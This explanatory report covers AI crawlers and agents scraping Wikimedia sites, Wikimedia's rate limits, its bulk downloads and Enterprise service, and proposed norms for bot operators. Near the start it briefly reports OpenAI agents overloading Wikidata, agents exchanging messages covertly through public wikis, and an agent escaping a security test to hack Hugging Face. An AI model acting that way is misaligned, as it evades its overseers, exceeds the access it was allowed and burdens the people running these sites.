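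Some news coverage went further than the Foundation did. Reuters reported that the Foundation thought the agents' activity seemed to have "triggered" the disruption, a stronger claim than "may have contributed". Novaknown's headline says OpenAI's agents cost Wikipedia's donors money. Deckelmann said the Foundation was already paying for increased bot activity, but the reports give no figure for OpenAI's share.

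Attributing the traffic to OpenAI is a judgment, but a reasonably well-supported one. Novaknown reports that the Foundation drew on its own investigation and on research by three outside groups, METR, Transluce and Ruby Hack. The behaviour also resembles other incidents. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents on a web-research test that spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. In the best-known case, which was more serious, an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*.

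OpenAI should be able to resolve much of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the company is reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity, which costs more than $500,000 a day. If those records include queries to Wikidata, OpenAI could compare them with the hours of the outage and with the pattern that engineers used to limit the last scraper. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved, but the Foundation has not said whether it was one of them.

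### Why robots.txt does not cover agents

A company that runs a crawler usually builds a program for that job, names it and decides whether it will read robots.txt. An agent may have no dedicated crawler, and might answer a question about population statistics by writing a few lines of code to query Wikidata, downloading pages with a general-purpose tool such as curl, or opening them in an ordinary browser. By default, curl identifies itself as curl, while an automated browser can look like Chrome. Neither checks robots.txt before making a request.

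A rule against GPTBot or ChatGPT-User therefore does not match an agent that works this way. The group for all bots could still apply, but only if the agent or its operator chose to read the file. The reports do not give the user agents that OpenAI's agents sent to Wikimedia, but the Foundation's complaint makes it likely that they lacked a recognisable name. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, quotes Deckelmann's concern about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". Both would have been much easier if each request had carried OpenAI's name.

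Even an agent that read robots.txt might have overloaded the query service. The service was built for developers to query with their own programs, so blocking all bots would turn those developers away. A robots.txt file also can't allow simple queries while blocking complex ones. It doesn't govern edits either, which depend on each wiki's permissions and policies.

The usual defence of user-triggered fetchers, that a person starts each visit, doesn't apply to all agents either. The agents that Willison describes were taking a test, so no reader was waiting for the pages they opened. If the agents on Wikimedia's sites were doing similar work, their visits were more like a company's own crawling than a person's browsing, and they could have run day and night without anyone asking a question.

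Proxies would make the source of a visit still harder to find. If the agents had succeeded in using Etherpad or the citation tool to fetch other websites, those sites would have logged requests from Wikimedia's servers. An owner who traced and blocked the address would have blocked Wikimedia's tool, and the agent could have switched to another tool.

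## Wikimedia's rules for bots and the downloads it offers

Wikimedia lets bots read its sites if they identify themselves and keep within published speed limits. It also gives away nearly all its text as bulk downloads, so a company that wants a copy of Wikipedia doesn't need to crawl it. Scrapers have kept crawling anyway, and in 2025 and 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation responded by setting stricter limits and making its servers enforce them.

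### The rules

Wikipedia's robots.txt has long left articles open to all bots except a list of named programs, mostly old tools for copying whole sites. It disallows special pages and addresses under /w/, where the software generates edit histories, old versions and other pages that are rarely cached. According to comments in the file, slow, friendly bots are welcome, but Wikimedia may block fast ones.

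The speeds themselves are in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Robot policy*, which dates from 2009 and which the Foundation rewrote in 2025. In December 2025 it set these limits:

| What the bot requests | Requests open at once | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | fewer than 10 | below 20 a second on average |
| REST API | fewer than 5 | below 10 a second |
| Action API, not logged in | 1 | below 5 a second |
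| Action API, logged in | 3 | 10 a second |
| Images, video and other media | 2 | 25 megabits a second in total |
| Bug tracker, code-review systems and similar sites | 1 | at least one second between requests |

The REST API returns finished pages or summaries from fixed addresses. The Action API is older and does much more, including searching and editing. Each limit covers all Wikimedia sites together, so a bot can't fetch 20 pages a second from the English Wikipedia and another 20 from the French one.

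The Foundation also asks operators to obey every line of robots.txt and to request articles at their ordinary addresses, where they are most likely to be cached. Bots should avoid requesting old versions and choose image sizes that the servers have already generated. A bot that receives a 429 status code should wait as long as the Retry-After header specifies. Before crawling, operators should check whether a download would meet their needs.

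A separate policy covers the user agent. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *access policy*, the preferred format gives the program's name and version, a way to contact its operator, and the software library it uses. An invented example is `TideMapper/1.2 (tides@example.org) python-requests/2.32`. The Foundation may block a program without warning if it sends no user agent.

Because scrapers forge user agents, operators of large crawlers can also publish a list of the internet addresses they use. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic* explains that the list must be on the domain given in the user agent, and that the Foundation downloads it daily. The Foundation rejects very broad lists, such as one covering all of Amazon's cloud. An operator blocked because of an impostor's behaviour can use its list to show that the requests came from someone else.

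According to the Wikimedia Foundation's notes from its 2025 session for developers, staff said in answer to a question that the robot policy was legally enforceable, though this probably depended on the jurisdiction.

### From guidance to enforcement

The session was part of a programme on responsible use of Wikimedia's infrastructure, which became an objective in the Foundation's plan for the year to June 2026. The programme has four parts: finding out who uses the data and how, building APIs that meet their needs, giving guidance on reuse and attribution, and preventing abuse. Staff argued that better access and enforcement had to be introduced together, because offering scrapers a convenient alternative would achieve little if they could keep scraping as before.

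In October 2025, engineers had tasks to enforce limits across all sites and to classify the 30 crawlers with the most traffic as known bots (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2025). By January, the servers were applying stricter limits to bots that broke the user-agent policy, including some harmless ones. *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026) describes how a tool for running Wikipedia classroom assignments began to receive 429 errors when it tried to log people in. An engineer traced the problem to the tool's user agent. The developers of Pywikibot, a toolkit for writing Wikipedia bots, learned that a compliant user agent should give them a higher limit (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026).

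The largest change came in March 2026. Tweed (2026), in *Add support for new global API limits*, announced hourly limits for the APIs across all Wikimedia projects. About a third of API requests came from clients that had not identified themselves, and the Foundation wanted to reduce that share. Engineers switched on the first limits on 12 March, according to Kinzler (2026), and Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) scheduled limits on identified traffic for the last week of April. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* gave these figures in March:

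| Client | Requests an hour |
|---|---|
| Identified only by its IP address | 500 |
| Compliant user agent, not logged in | "low", with no number yet |
| Web browser, not logged in | 1,000 |
| Logged-in bot | 10,000 |
| Bots that a wiki community has approved, tools on Wikimedia's own cloud servers, and clients the Foundation knows well | "very high" |

A limit of 500 requests an hour allows one every 7.2 seconds, and 10,000 an hour allows about 2.8 a second. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia REST API* once asked programs to stay below 200 requests a second, or 720,000 an hour. The Foundation also used to discourage bots from logging in to read pages, because caches work better for anonymous requests, but its new limits are higher for bots that log in.

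These limits have two weaknesses against determined scrapers. The limits apply to the APIs, but staff said in 2025 that most companies were scraping web pages instead. A scraper using 1,000 home connections, each making 500 requests an hour, could also still collect every English Wikipedia article in about 14 hours.

*Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), a New York Times article from July, reported that the Foundation could stop only about 30% of abusive requests. The article gives a figure of about 1.5 billion a day, but doesn't make clear whether this is all abusive requests, in which case about 1 billion get through each day, or only those the Foundation stops, in which case about 3.5 billion do. The article also attributes nearly a third of Wikimedia's most intensive bandwidth demands to scrapers. That is far below the 65% of expensive traffic that the Foundation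 reported in April 2025, but the two figures may measure different things, so they don't show that the limits have worked.

The day after the first API limits began, Piotr Gackowski, a volunteer who had been making more than 100,000 edits a month to image descriptions on Wikimedia Commons, wrote that two of his main tools had practically stopped working. Kinzler, an engineer at the Foundation, replied that it didn't want to break community tools but couldn't tell them apart from commercial scrapers unless users logged in or the tools ran on Wikimedia's cloud servers. *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits*, a discussion among users of the data-cleaning program OpenRefine, describes how the people running a service that matches names in spreadsheets to Wikidata entries redirected its traffic from a private server to one on Wikimedia's cloud, where the limits didn't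 apply.

### Eighty-two days or half an hour

The English Wikipedia had 7,052,247 articles in September 2025. A crawler that fetched one a second, without stopping, would need almost 82 days to collect them:

7,052,247 ÷ 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 81.6 days

The compressed text of those articles was about 24 gigabytes in October 2024. At 100 megabits a second, a common home connection speed, someone could download it in about 32 minutes. According to Wikipedia's database download page, an earlier 19-gigabyte version expands to more than 86 gigabytes when unpacked, which still fits on an ordinary laptop.

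One request a second is a polite speed, though, and the rules allow much more:

| Method | Speed | Time for every English article |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, polite crawler | 1 a second | 82 days |
| Web pages, just under the robot policy's limit | 20 a second | 4 days |
| API, logged-in bot | 10,000 an hour | 29 days |
| API, unidentified client | 500 an hour | 588 days |
| Data dump | one 24-gigabyte file at 100 megabits a second | 32 minutes |

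The API rows assume one article per request. Some API requests can return a batch of pages, which would shorten those times.

So a company could copy every English article in four days without breaking the speed limit for web pages, which gives it less reason to use the download than if crawling took 82 days. The download still puts much less load on Wikimedia's servers, because it is a single file prepared in advance, while a crawler makes seven million requests, many of which miss the cache.

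A crawler that follows every link takes much longer, because articles make up only 11% of the English Wikipedia's 64 million pages. The rest include discussions, user pages and redirects. At one page a second, fetching all 64 million would take about two years, not counting old versions.

### Ways to get the data without scraping

| Source | What it contains | Format | How fresh | Cost | Whom it suits |
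|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data dumps | text of every public wiki, database tables, Wikidata | mostly wiki markup in XML | monthly for wiki text | free | people who train models or study whole wikis |
| Public APIs | chosen pages, summaries and file details | HTML or JSON | current | free within the limits | apps that need particular pages |
| EventStreams | a notice of each edit, without the article's text | JSON | within seconds | free | people who keep a copy up to date |
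| Kaggle dataset | English and French articles, divided into parts | JSON | occasional snapshots | free | experiments and teaching |
| Wikimedia Enterprise | articles and other data from several projects | JSON, including HTML | up to real time | free accounts, and paid plans at undisclosed prices | search engines and AI assistants |

JSON is a common text format that labels each piece of data, so a program can pick out an article's title or date without searching the page for it.

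The data dumps are the oldest of the downloads Wikimedia offers, and anyone can download them. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* also lists page-view statistics, search indexes and copies for reading offline. Each IP address may open up to three connections at a time, and the Foundation now enforces its user-agent policy for downloads too. Other organisations host copies, which reduces traffic on Wikimedia's servers.

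The dumps became less convenient for some users in January 2026, when the Foundation stopped publishing a partial update in the middle of each month. It gave no notice, and an engineer admitted in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) that it should have. The Foundation also introduced a new export that engineers consider more stable but that doesn't combine each wiki's pages into one file. The older file of current articles, which most people want, is still available.

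The change confused even regular users. Two small files listing pages and their categories now appeared once a month instead of twice. In *SQL metadata files problem*, the bot operator The Anome believed that the Foundation had stopped producing them, and put a bot on hold because the full dumps, with their terabytes of text, were too much to handle.

The APIs suit a program that needs the latest version of a few pages, such as a travel app that shows the first paragraph of a town's article. In April 2026 Wikimedia also released a trial version of an Attribution API, which supplies the credit line for an article or image and makes it harder for companies to argue that working out whom to credit is too difficult.

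EventStreams is a public feed of changes to all of Wikimedia's wikis. A program opens one connection and receives a short notice whenever someone edits a page. The notice gives the page's title, the time and the version number, and the program can then fetch the new text. A company could download a dump once and use the feed to find out which pages need replacing.

That works well for a single small wiki but is difficult at full scale. The New York Times article says Wikipedia's editors make 324 edits a minute, which is 19,440 an hour. A logged-in bot that fetched the page from an API after each edit would need almost twice as many requests as its hourly limit allows. It could make fewer requests by fetching several pages at once, or by waiting and fetching a much-edited page only once. It could also stay within the robot policy by fetching the ordinary web pages instead, at about 5.4 requests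 a second.

Kaggle is a Google-owned site where people share datasets and compete to build models from them. Wikimedia Enterprise released a trial dataset there in April 2025, with summaries, article sections and the facts from information boxes already separated. Its main attraction is that students can start using it without learning Wikipedia's markup. *AI Giants Share Wikipedia’s Costs* says the dataset is for noncommercial AI training, but this is doubtful because the licence on Wikipedia's text permits commercial use.

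### Wikimedia Enterprise

Wikimedia Enterprise is the Foundation's commercial service for organisations that use its content heavily. It charges for speed, convenience and guaranteed service, while the content itself stays free. The service offers three ways to get articles (Wikimedia Enterprise, 2026). The On-demand API returns the latest version of a requested article. The Snapshot API supplies a whole language edition as one file, with hourly updates. The Realtime API sends each change as it happens.

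Each article in Wikimedia Enterprise's downloadable files takes up one line of JSON with its title, address, language, date of last change and full text in HTML, according to the service's description of the format. The service can also save customers a good deal of programming. Its *2025 Year in Review* describes new machine-readable versions of tables, and citations linked to the part of the article they support. Scrapers often garble tables with merged cells and lose track of which source supports which statement. These features may be more useful than the extra speed for an AI assistant that has to cite its answers.

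A free account gives access to the On-demand and Snapshot APIs with limited updates. Paying customers can get the Realtime API, more requests and help from staff.

On 15 January 2026, Wikipedia's 25th birthday, the service named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time. The other partners were Google, which had been one since 2022, Ecosia, Nomic, Pleias, ProRata and Reef Media. *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* reports that Amazon and Meta already had unannounced agreements, while Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity had signed up within the previous year. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and ByteDance were not on the list, but they could still be paying customers, because customers may choose to stay anonymous.

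Wikimedia Enterprise's financial report covers the year to June 2025:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $8.3 million, up from $3.4 million |
| Expenses | $4.4 million |
| Profit | $3.9 million |
| Total profit since January 2022 | $646,000 |
| Customers on the paid tier in June 2025 | 13 |

The revenue was 4% of the Foundation's total. It would cover about two weeks of the Foundation's annual budget, which the New York Times article puts at $208.6 million, and the profit would cover about one week. The average revenue across the 13 customers was $638,000, but this isn't a typical price, because they include organisations on trial periods and others that contribute services instead of money.

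Enterprise also says that its contracts have reduced scraping on the public servers, but it has published no figures for the reduction. The claim is plausible because a customer with a real-time feed has little reason to crawl the same articles. However, a contract does not guarantee that every team in a large company will use the feed.

### Why scrapers crawl anyway

Foundation staff told the developers' session that text dumps had not stopped bots from scraping text. The dumps may still have reduced scraping, since nobody knows how much more there would be without them. Scraper operators rarely explain their choices, so most accounts of their motives are inferred from what the downloads lack and how the bots behave.

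The best-supported reason is that the downloads leave out images and other media. An older version of the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* said there were no image dumps, and the August 2026 list offers structured data about the files on Commons but still not the files themselves. This fits the 50% growth in bandwidth that the Foundation reported, which came from media downloads.

A bot that obeyed the robot policy's limit of 25 megabits a second would need about ten years to download all of Commons, which is about a petabyte (a million gigabytes). Wikimedia Finland's estimate of three months for the same job implies an average speed of about a gigabit a second, 40 times the limit. An organisation that needs the whole collection therefore has to ask for an exemption or break the rules.

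An opinion article in The Signpost (2025) argued that the Foundation's own failings might be a major cause of its scraping problem, alongside irresponsible scrapers. Some developers at the 2025 session also wanted a Commons dump. One said that no API can anticipate every use, and that people need to download the data and work on it with their own computers. Staff replied that a dump would face technical and perhaps legal difficulties, and wouldn't stop the scrapers.

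An image dump would let careful users stop requesting millions of separate files, but each complete copy would still transfer a petabyte. If a hundred AI companies each took one, they could put a heavy load on the network unless other organisations hosted copies. The comparison with text is weaker than staff suggested, because companies that scrape text could have downloaded it for free instead, and those that scrape images never had that option.

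The second common explanation is that dumps contain wiki markup, the code that editors type. This is true of the main files. An editor might write `{{convert|10|km}}`, which readers see as "10 kilometres (6.2 mi)". The distance in miles doesn't appear in the dump, so a developer has to run Wikipedia's templates to get it. Some information boxes also take facts from Wikidata that aren't in the article's own text.

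But anyone with a free Enterprise account can download the finished pages as HTML, so companies no longer have to scrape to avoid dealing with markup. This is conjecture, but some developers may still scrape because they don't know about the HTML files, don't want to register, or already have software that extracts text from web pages and would have to write new code to read Wikimedia's files.

Dumps also lag behind the site. Wikipedia's editors make 324 edits a minute, or about 14 million a month, and a user who relies on monthly dumps misses all of them until the next dump. The delay has grown since the Foundation dropped the mid-month update. It probably matters little for training, because developers take months to train and release a model, and a month-old article on the French Revolution is nearly as good as today's. But a search engine or assistant needs the current page to answer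 questions about last night's election. The lag can therefore explain visits by search crawlers and user-triggered fetchers much better than visits by training crawlers.

Some visitors have no use for a bulk download. If someone asks an assistant when a bridge opened, its fetcher needs only one article, not a 24-gigabyte download. The fetcher could use an API instead, but its developers would have to write a special rule for Wikipedia.

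The most likely reason for much of the scraping is that a general crawler treats every site alike. Its developers write one program that follows links across the web, and it reaches Wikipedia along with millions of other sites. To use the dump instead, someone would have to notice that it exists, write code to process it and tell the crawler to skip Wikipedia. The company would have to do this work, while most of the savings would go to Wikimedia.

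The evidence for this is indirect but fairly good. Crawlers also visit Wikimedia's bug tracker, which hardly anyone looking for encyclopedic text would choose. Petrillo and Müller add that newer companies don't understand what their crawling costs or what support the projects need. A company that had never considered the cost would have no reason to look for a download.

### The dispute over charging

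Wikipedia's licence lets companies use the text commercially without paying, so none of them has to become an Enterprise customer. The Foundation can charge only for a better service than the free one. This gives some volunteers a reason to worry about tighter limits on the free APIs, because each new limit also makes the paid service more attractive.

When the Foundation announced the new API limits, it suggested Enterprise as an option for high-volume use. Sohom Datta, a volunteer developer, raised concerns the same day on Wikitech-l (2026), the mailing list for Wikimedia's developers. Datta thought that people who had spent hours writing and organising the data should never have to pay to get it back or feel pushed towards a closed service, but saw AI start-ups differently. The Foundation replied that it was not asking volunteers to move to Enterprise, that they could request free access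 for work that served its mission, and that the limits partly existed to protect the free APIs for them.

Nobody in that exchange objected to charging large companies. The practical difficulty is telling those companies apart from volunteers, and some of that work falls on the volunteers, who have to rewrite tools or apply for approval. Datta pointed out that there was no evidence that small community bots had caused the overload.

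Speakers at Wikimania (2026), the annual conference of Wikimedia's volunteers and staff, disagreed more about the principle. Chris Albon, who directs machine learning at the Foundation, called Wikipedia a gift to society and didn't want to demand anything in exchange. He was glad to find volunteers' work in ChatGPT's answers. But he said this didn't entitle large companies to "burn down our servers".

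Ilario Valdelli of Wikimedia Switzerland thought a gift could turn into extraction. He compared Wikipedia to a spring where anyone may drink, until somebody takes the water to cool a data centre. But he didn't want to make giving back compulsory.

The comparison with water is helpful but incomplete, because water that cools a data centre is no longer there to drink, while an article remains available however many companies copy it. Scrapers can, however, use up server capacity. That supports charging for heavy use of the servers more clearly than charging for the text, and gives little reason to charge a company that downloads one dump from a copy hosted by another organisation.

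Lane Becker, who negotiates Enterprise's contracts, called the free licences "our greatest strength and our greatest weakness". Companies have little reason to pay for something they already have, so Becker can put little financial pressure on them. He thought Wikimedia's moral standing gave it more influence, but admitted that the organisation had not yet worked out how to use that influence.

Charging companies could also make the Foundation depend on them. Its policy limits Enterprise to 30% of total revenue, so that most of its money continues to come from readers' small donations. Based on 2024–25 revenue, the limit would be about $62 million, seven and a half times what Enterprise earned. For now, the Foundation is much more exposed to a fall in donations than to pressure from a customer.

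Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, supports charging AI companies for heavy use but opposes any retreat from free content. At the conference he described a kind of visitor that Enterprise can't easily bill, an AI agent running on a person's own computer. Someone who now reads three or four articles a month may soon read none while their agent opens fifty. That person would use Wikipedia more than before but never see a request to donate.

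## What good-faith access to data would require

Wikimedia can charge a company that signs a contract, but most bots visit without one and are subject to few legal requirements. Several groups have therefore proposed voluntary rules for bot operators. These cover how a bot fetches pages and what its operator should do afterwards.

The most detailed proposal about fetching is *Crawler best practices* (Illyes, Kühlewind and Kohn, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF. It sets out six practices, from obeying robots.txt to publishing the IP addresses a crawler uses. The draft is not a standard. An earlier version by Illyes and colleagues had expired by 11 October 2026, and the newer one was due to expire on 23 October.

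In October, after investigating OpenAI's agents, the Wikimedia Foundation demanded, at a minimum, AI systems that nonprofit site owners could "easily identify, and choose how they interact with our services", as Greig reported. Cloudflare had asked for something similar in an August 2025 post, where it accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare also wanted operators to use a separate bot for each activity, so that site owners could allow some activities and block others.

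Creative Commons, the nonprofit that wrote Wikipedia's licence, proposed CC signals in June 2025. People who publish a collection would attach a statement of what they expect from AI developers who use it. They could ask for credit, support for the collection, support for the wider pool of free material, or an AI system that is open.

The most ambitious proposal, in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), is that by 2030 large-scale access should depend on commitments that help sustain free knowledge. Wikimedia Switzerland commissioned the white paper, which Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a European think tank, wrote with Ilario Valdelli of Wikimedia Switzerland. They present the proposal as a starting point for discussion, and it is not Wikimedia policy.

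| Duty | Who has asked for it |
|---|---|
| Identify yourself truthfully | Illyes and colleagues, Wikimedia Foundation, Cloudflare |
| Read and follow the site's rules | Illyes and colleagues, Wikimedia Foundation, Cloudflare |
| Keep load low and back off when told | Illyes and colleagues, Wikimedia Foundation, Cloudflare |
| Use a bulk download where one exists | Wikimedia Foundation |
| Fetch once and share | Illyes and colleagues on caching, Wikimedia Foundation on shared copies of its downloads |
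| Credit the source | Wikimedia Foundation, Creative Commons, Tarkowski and Valdelli |
| Contribute to costs when use is heavy | Wikimedia Foundation, Creative Commons, Tarkowski and Valdelli |

### Honest names and separate purposes

A site owner who doesn't know who runs a bot can't set a rule for it or complain to anyone. Illyes and colleagues want each crawler's user agent to identify its owner and purpose and link to a page about it. They say that page should explain how the operator uses the data, give a contact address and show the robots.txt lines that would block the crawler.

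They write that the vast majority of large crawlers already follow their six practices. This seems optimistic for AI crawlers, because Liu and colleagues found published address lists for only nine of the 21 AI bots they studied.

An outsider can check a bot's name against its operator's published addresses or a cryptographic signature. A working group described by the IETF (2026) is developing standard methods for using such signatures. Showing that a company doesn't also send unnamed bots is much harder. Cloudflare's test with new domains can detect one, but it only works with a service that answers questions about the pages it has fetched.

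Operators also have a reason to hide their bots' identities, because a bot that gives its real name is easier to block. Wikimedia tries to reverse this incentive by offering higher API limits to clients that identify themselves, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

Cloudflare's call for separate crawlers addresses a problem raised at the Internet Architecture Board's 2024 workshop on AI opt-outs. Participants pointed out that publishers who block a crawler to avoid AI training may also lose search traffic if the same crawler is used for both. Nottingham and Krishnan report that some feared such blocking would lead to "locking down the Web".

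But separate crawlers can increase the load on a site. If a search crawler and a training crawler each fetch the same million pages, the server handles two million requests, when one crawler could have collected the pages for both uses. A usage preference avoids this duplication, but the site owner has to trust the company to keep the two uses separate. Cloudflare accepted that tradeoff in September 2026 when it let Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot keep their access to sites that refuse training.

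### Following the site's rules

Obeying robots.txt is the least controversial item in the draft. Illyes and colleagues also ask crawlers to respect X-Robots-Tag, a header a server can send with an individual page or file. Crawlers shouldn't try to get past logins, paywalls or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles sites use to tell people from programs) unless the site owner agrees.

Researchers can test whether a crawler stays off disallowed pages, as some at Duke University did, but server logs don't reveal whether its operator follows rules about how content is used. According to Nottingham and Krishnan, the reason workshop participants noted most for the lack of trust between publishers and AI companies was that there was no way to monitor compliance.

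A duty to obey every rule would also let a company keep out researchers who study it. Illyes and colleagues therefore let operators exempt research crawlers from any of the practices if they document the reason. Operators can do the same for crawlers that look for malware or privacy problems, or that are covered by a contract. This protects useful work, but the research crawlers are "self-declared", so almost any AI developer could describe its crawling as research. A stricter version might require the operator to publish its research question and results, or to have a university vouch for the project.

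The draft defines a crawler as a program that makes requests without a person directly starting each one, so it does not specify what user-triggered fetchers should do.

### Keeping the load low

Illyes and colleagues want crawlers to slow down when a server returns errors, and preferably also when its responses take longer than usual. Slower responses give an earlier warning, because by the time a server returns errors, readers may be seeing them too. Crawlers should also try to visit when a site has few human visitors. That would help a German museum's site more than Wikipedia, which has readers in every time zone.

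The Wikimedia Foundation asks bots to slow down when their requests take more work to answer. If a request to its Action API takes more than one second, the bot should wait five seconds before sending another. A bot whose requests each take two seconds could then send about 12,300 a day, compared with almost 432,000 at the ordinary limit of just under five requests a second for bots that aren't logged in.

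This is the easiest duty for a site owner to check, because the server log records every request and its time. Outsiders can check it by setting up a test site, as Chen and colleagues did.

Polite crawlers can still overload a small site if many arrive together. Only the site's operator can see the total traffic, so the operator has to tell crawlers when to slow down and set limits that are clear enough to follow.

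### Downloads and shared copies

The Flickr Foundation's *Working with snapshots of structured data on Wikimedia Commons* shows how a download can replace a crawl. The foundation's developers wanted to find all the Flickr photos on Commons. Instead of crawling every file's page, they downloaded machine-readable data about the whole collection and searched it on their own computers.

An outsider can't easily tell whether a company has ignored a suitable download. The company may be crawling for something the download leaves out, and if it got its copy from another host, it won't appear in Wikimedia's download logs. A fair test would be to ask the company what it needed that the download didn't contain, since it has no good reason to crawl if the download had everything it needed.

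Even where crawling is necessary, a crawler doesn't have to download an unchanged page repeatedly. Illyes and colleagues want crawlers to follow HTTP's caching rules, which let a server specify how long a copy stays fresh. A crawler can also check whether a page has changed since its last visit. If it hasn't, the server can reply with status code 304 instead of sending the page again. Repeated full downloads of unchanged pages are easy to find in a server log.

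Companies could avoid more repeat downloads by sharing copies between their own teams. Separate organisations can also share copies, as Common Crawl's users do. The Wikimedia Foundation asks people to consider downloading its dumps from other hosts.

Shared copies have a drawback for the people whose work they contain. If a photographer finds a stolen picture on Commons and has it removed, the copies elsewhere remain. Preferences can also get lost because, as Nottingham and Krishnan note, robots.txt is separate from the content, so someone who moves a page to another site has to transfer its preferences as well. Anyone who hosts a shared copy should keep the original licences and preferences with it and pass on later deletions.

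### Credit and payment

In November 2025 the Foundation asked AI developers to credit its volunteers and to use Wikimedia Enterprise for large-scale access (Çıtak, 2025, *Wikipedia tells AI companies to stop scraping and start paying*). Credit lets readers check an answer and may bring some of them back to the source. Anyone can test whether an assistant gives credit by asking it a question and looking for a link to the article it used.

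That test works only when an assistant has looked something up. If a model answers from its training, nobody can identify which pages produced the answer, as participants in Nottingham and Krishnan's workshop said. A developer could still publish a list of its training sources, which would acknowledge Wikipedia's contribution in general, but readers still wouldn't know which article to check.

Links may also bring back few readers. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite a Pew Research Center study in which only 1% of people who saw an AI summary in their search results clicked on a link inside it. Crediting Wikipedia is still worthwhile for the sake of accuracy, but it probably won't replace the donors and editors Wikipedia loses.

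Payment is harder for outsiders to check because Enterprise's customers can remain anonymous. Prices depend on how often a customer wants updates and how much support it needs, according to heise online's *Wikipedia becomes fee-based for AI bots*.

A payment could cover the cost of a company's requests or the value of Wikipedia to its products. Suppose, for illustration, that uncached requests cost Wikimedia $5 million a year and one company makes 4% of them. Its share of the cost is $200,000, however much it earns. A payment based on value might be far larger, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. It would also need a separate argument that companies owe something for the content itself, because the duty not to burden other people's servers only justifies covering the cost of the requests.

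### A developer who wants all of Commons

Suppose a developer at a small company wants every file on Wikimedia Commons to train an image model. Wikipedia's article *Wikimedia Commons* gives 141 million files for May 2026, slightly fewer than the Foundation's 144 million a year earlier, so the two figures probably use different methods of counting. At ten requests a second, fetching 144 million files would take about 167 days:

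144,000,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 167 days

This calculation ignores the size of the files. Meta-Wiki's *Wikimedia Commons* reports 115 million files and 597 terabytes for 2025, or about 5.2 megabytes a file. At ten such files a second, the developer would use about 415 megabits a second, nearly 17 times the 25 megabits that Wikimedia's robot policy allows. The limit on bandwidth therefore matters far more than the number of requests:

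| What the developer fetches | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 million originals | 10 a second, breaking the bandwidth limit | 167 days |
| All 144 million originals | 25 megabits a second | about 7.6 years |
| Small copies of every file, assumed to average 100 kilobytes | 10 a second, or 8 megabits a second | 167 days |
| 2 million chosen originals | 25 megabits a second | about 38 days |

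A full petabyte would take about ten years at the permitted speed.

Some of the duties are clear. The developer should name the company in the user agent, include a contact address, fetch no more than two files at once and stop when the server sends an instruction to wait. The developer may not fetch originals at ten a second, even though the files are free to reuse.

The developer should also start with the information Wikimedia offers in bulk. For many files it includes the source, licence and date, which the developer can use to choose a smaller set before requesting any images. Training a model to identify birds, for example, doesn't require 144 million files. Many image models work with small pictures, so the developer may also be able to use reduced copies in sizes Wikimedia has already made. Even those requests will often miss the cache, so 167 days of them is still a burden.

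No bulk download of the images themselves is available. A user requested one on Wikimedia Phabricator, complaining that existing links led to old media dumps from around 2013 and asking for a new dump at least once a year. The user also suggested leaving out files that the Internet Archive or the Library of Congress already holds. The developer could fetch those files from the archives now, within the archives' own limits. Wikimedia has also backed up Commons regularly since about 2021, but those backups aren't public.

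If the developer needs every original, the next step is to ask the Wikimedia Foundation, which gives an email address for questions about high-volume access. The Foundation might agree to a faster transfer at quiet times. At one gigabit a second, transferring the originals would take about 69 days. The developer could offer to pay for the transfer and host the copy for others, though storing about 750 terabytes and keeping up with deletions would be a large commitment for a small company.

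The proposed norms don't settle what happens if the Foundation refuses or never replies. The licence doesn't entitle the developer to all the bandwidth the project needs, so it makes sense to stay within the limit and train on fewer pictures. But if the Foundation keeps refusing everyone, it becomes harder to blame developers for the lack of a practical way to get a collection meant to be shared.

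Crediting creators is also difficult. The developer can store each picture's creator and licence details with the training files and publish those details. But when the finished model generates a picture of a bridge, it can't identify the photographers whose work shaped that picture. How developers would pay is also unresolved, because Enterprise's three article services don't include a copy of Commons.

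### Do free licences create a duty to give back?

The first argument against such a duty is that the licence already allows commercial use without payment, so asking for payment later looks like changing the terms. The Wikimedia Foundation's API guidelines distinguish access from reuse, stating that one of their terms "does nothing to limit" reuse under the free licences.

In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) accept that scraping for AI is probably lawful but consider it unethical. They argue that volunteers can't agree to public-interest uses while refusing corporate ones, and that AI companies turn the volunteers' work into private models without returning anything. They propose a levy on heavy commercial use. Google had been a paying Wikimedia customer since 2022, before the scraping crisis, though their article makes it sound as if Wikimedia sought such customers only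 afterwards.

Tarkowski and Valdelli argue that Wikimedia had little to fall back on when the benefits it received from Google shrank, because no agreement required Google to provide them. Google's search engine used Wikipedia's articles and sent back readers, some of whom became donors and editors. Google also gave Wikimedia more than $10 million before it became an Enterprise customer. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite Cloudflare's estimate that Google crawled two pages for every visitor it sent to publishers in 2020, and 18 by mid-2025.

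Those figures show that publishers across the web are getting less from the exchange, but not that Wikipedia's licence promised visitors. If companies owe something, fairness is the better reason. A company that deliberately builds its business on a resource other people maintain should help maintain it when it can easily afford to. A student who looks up a date also benefits, but adds almost nothing to the costs and has no profits to share.

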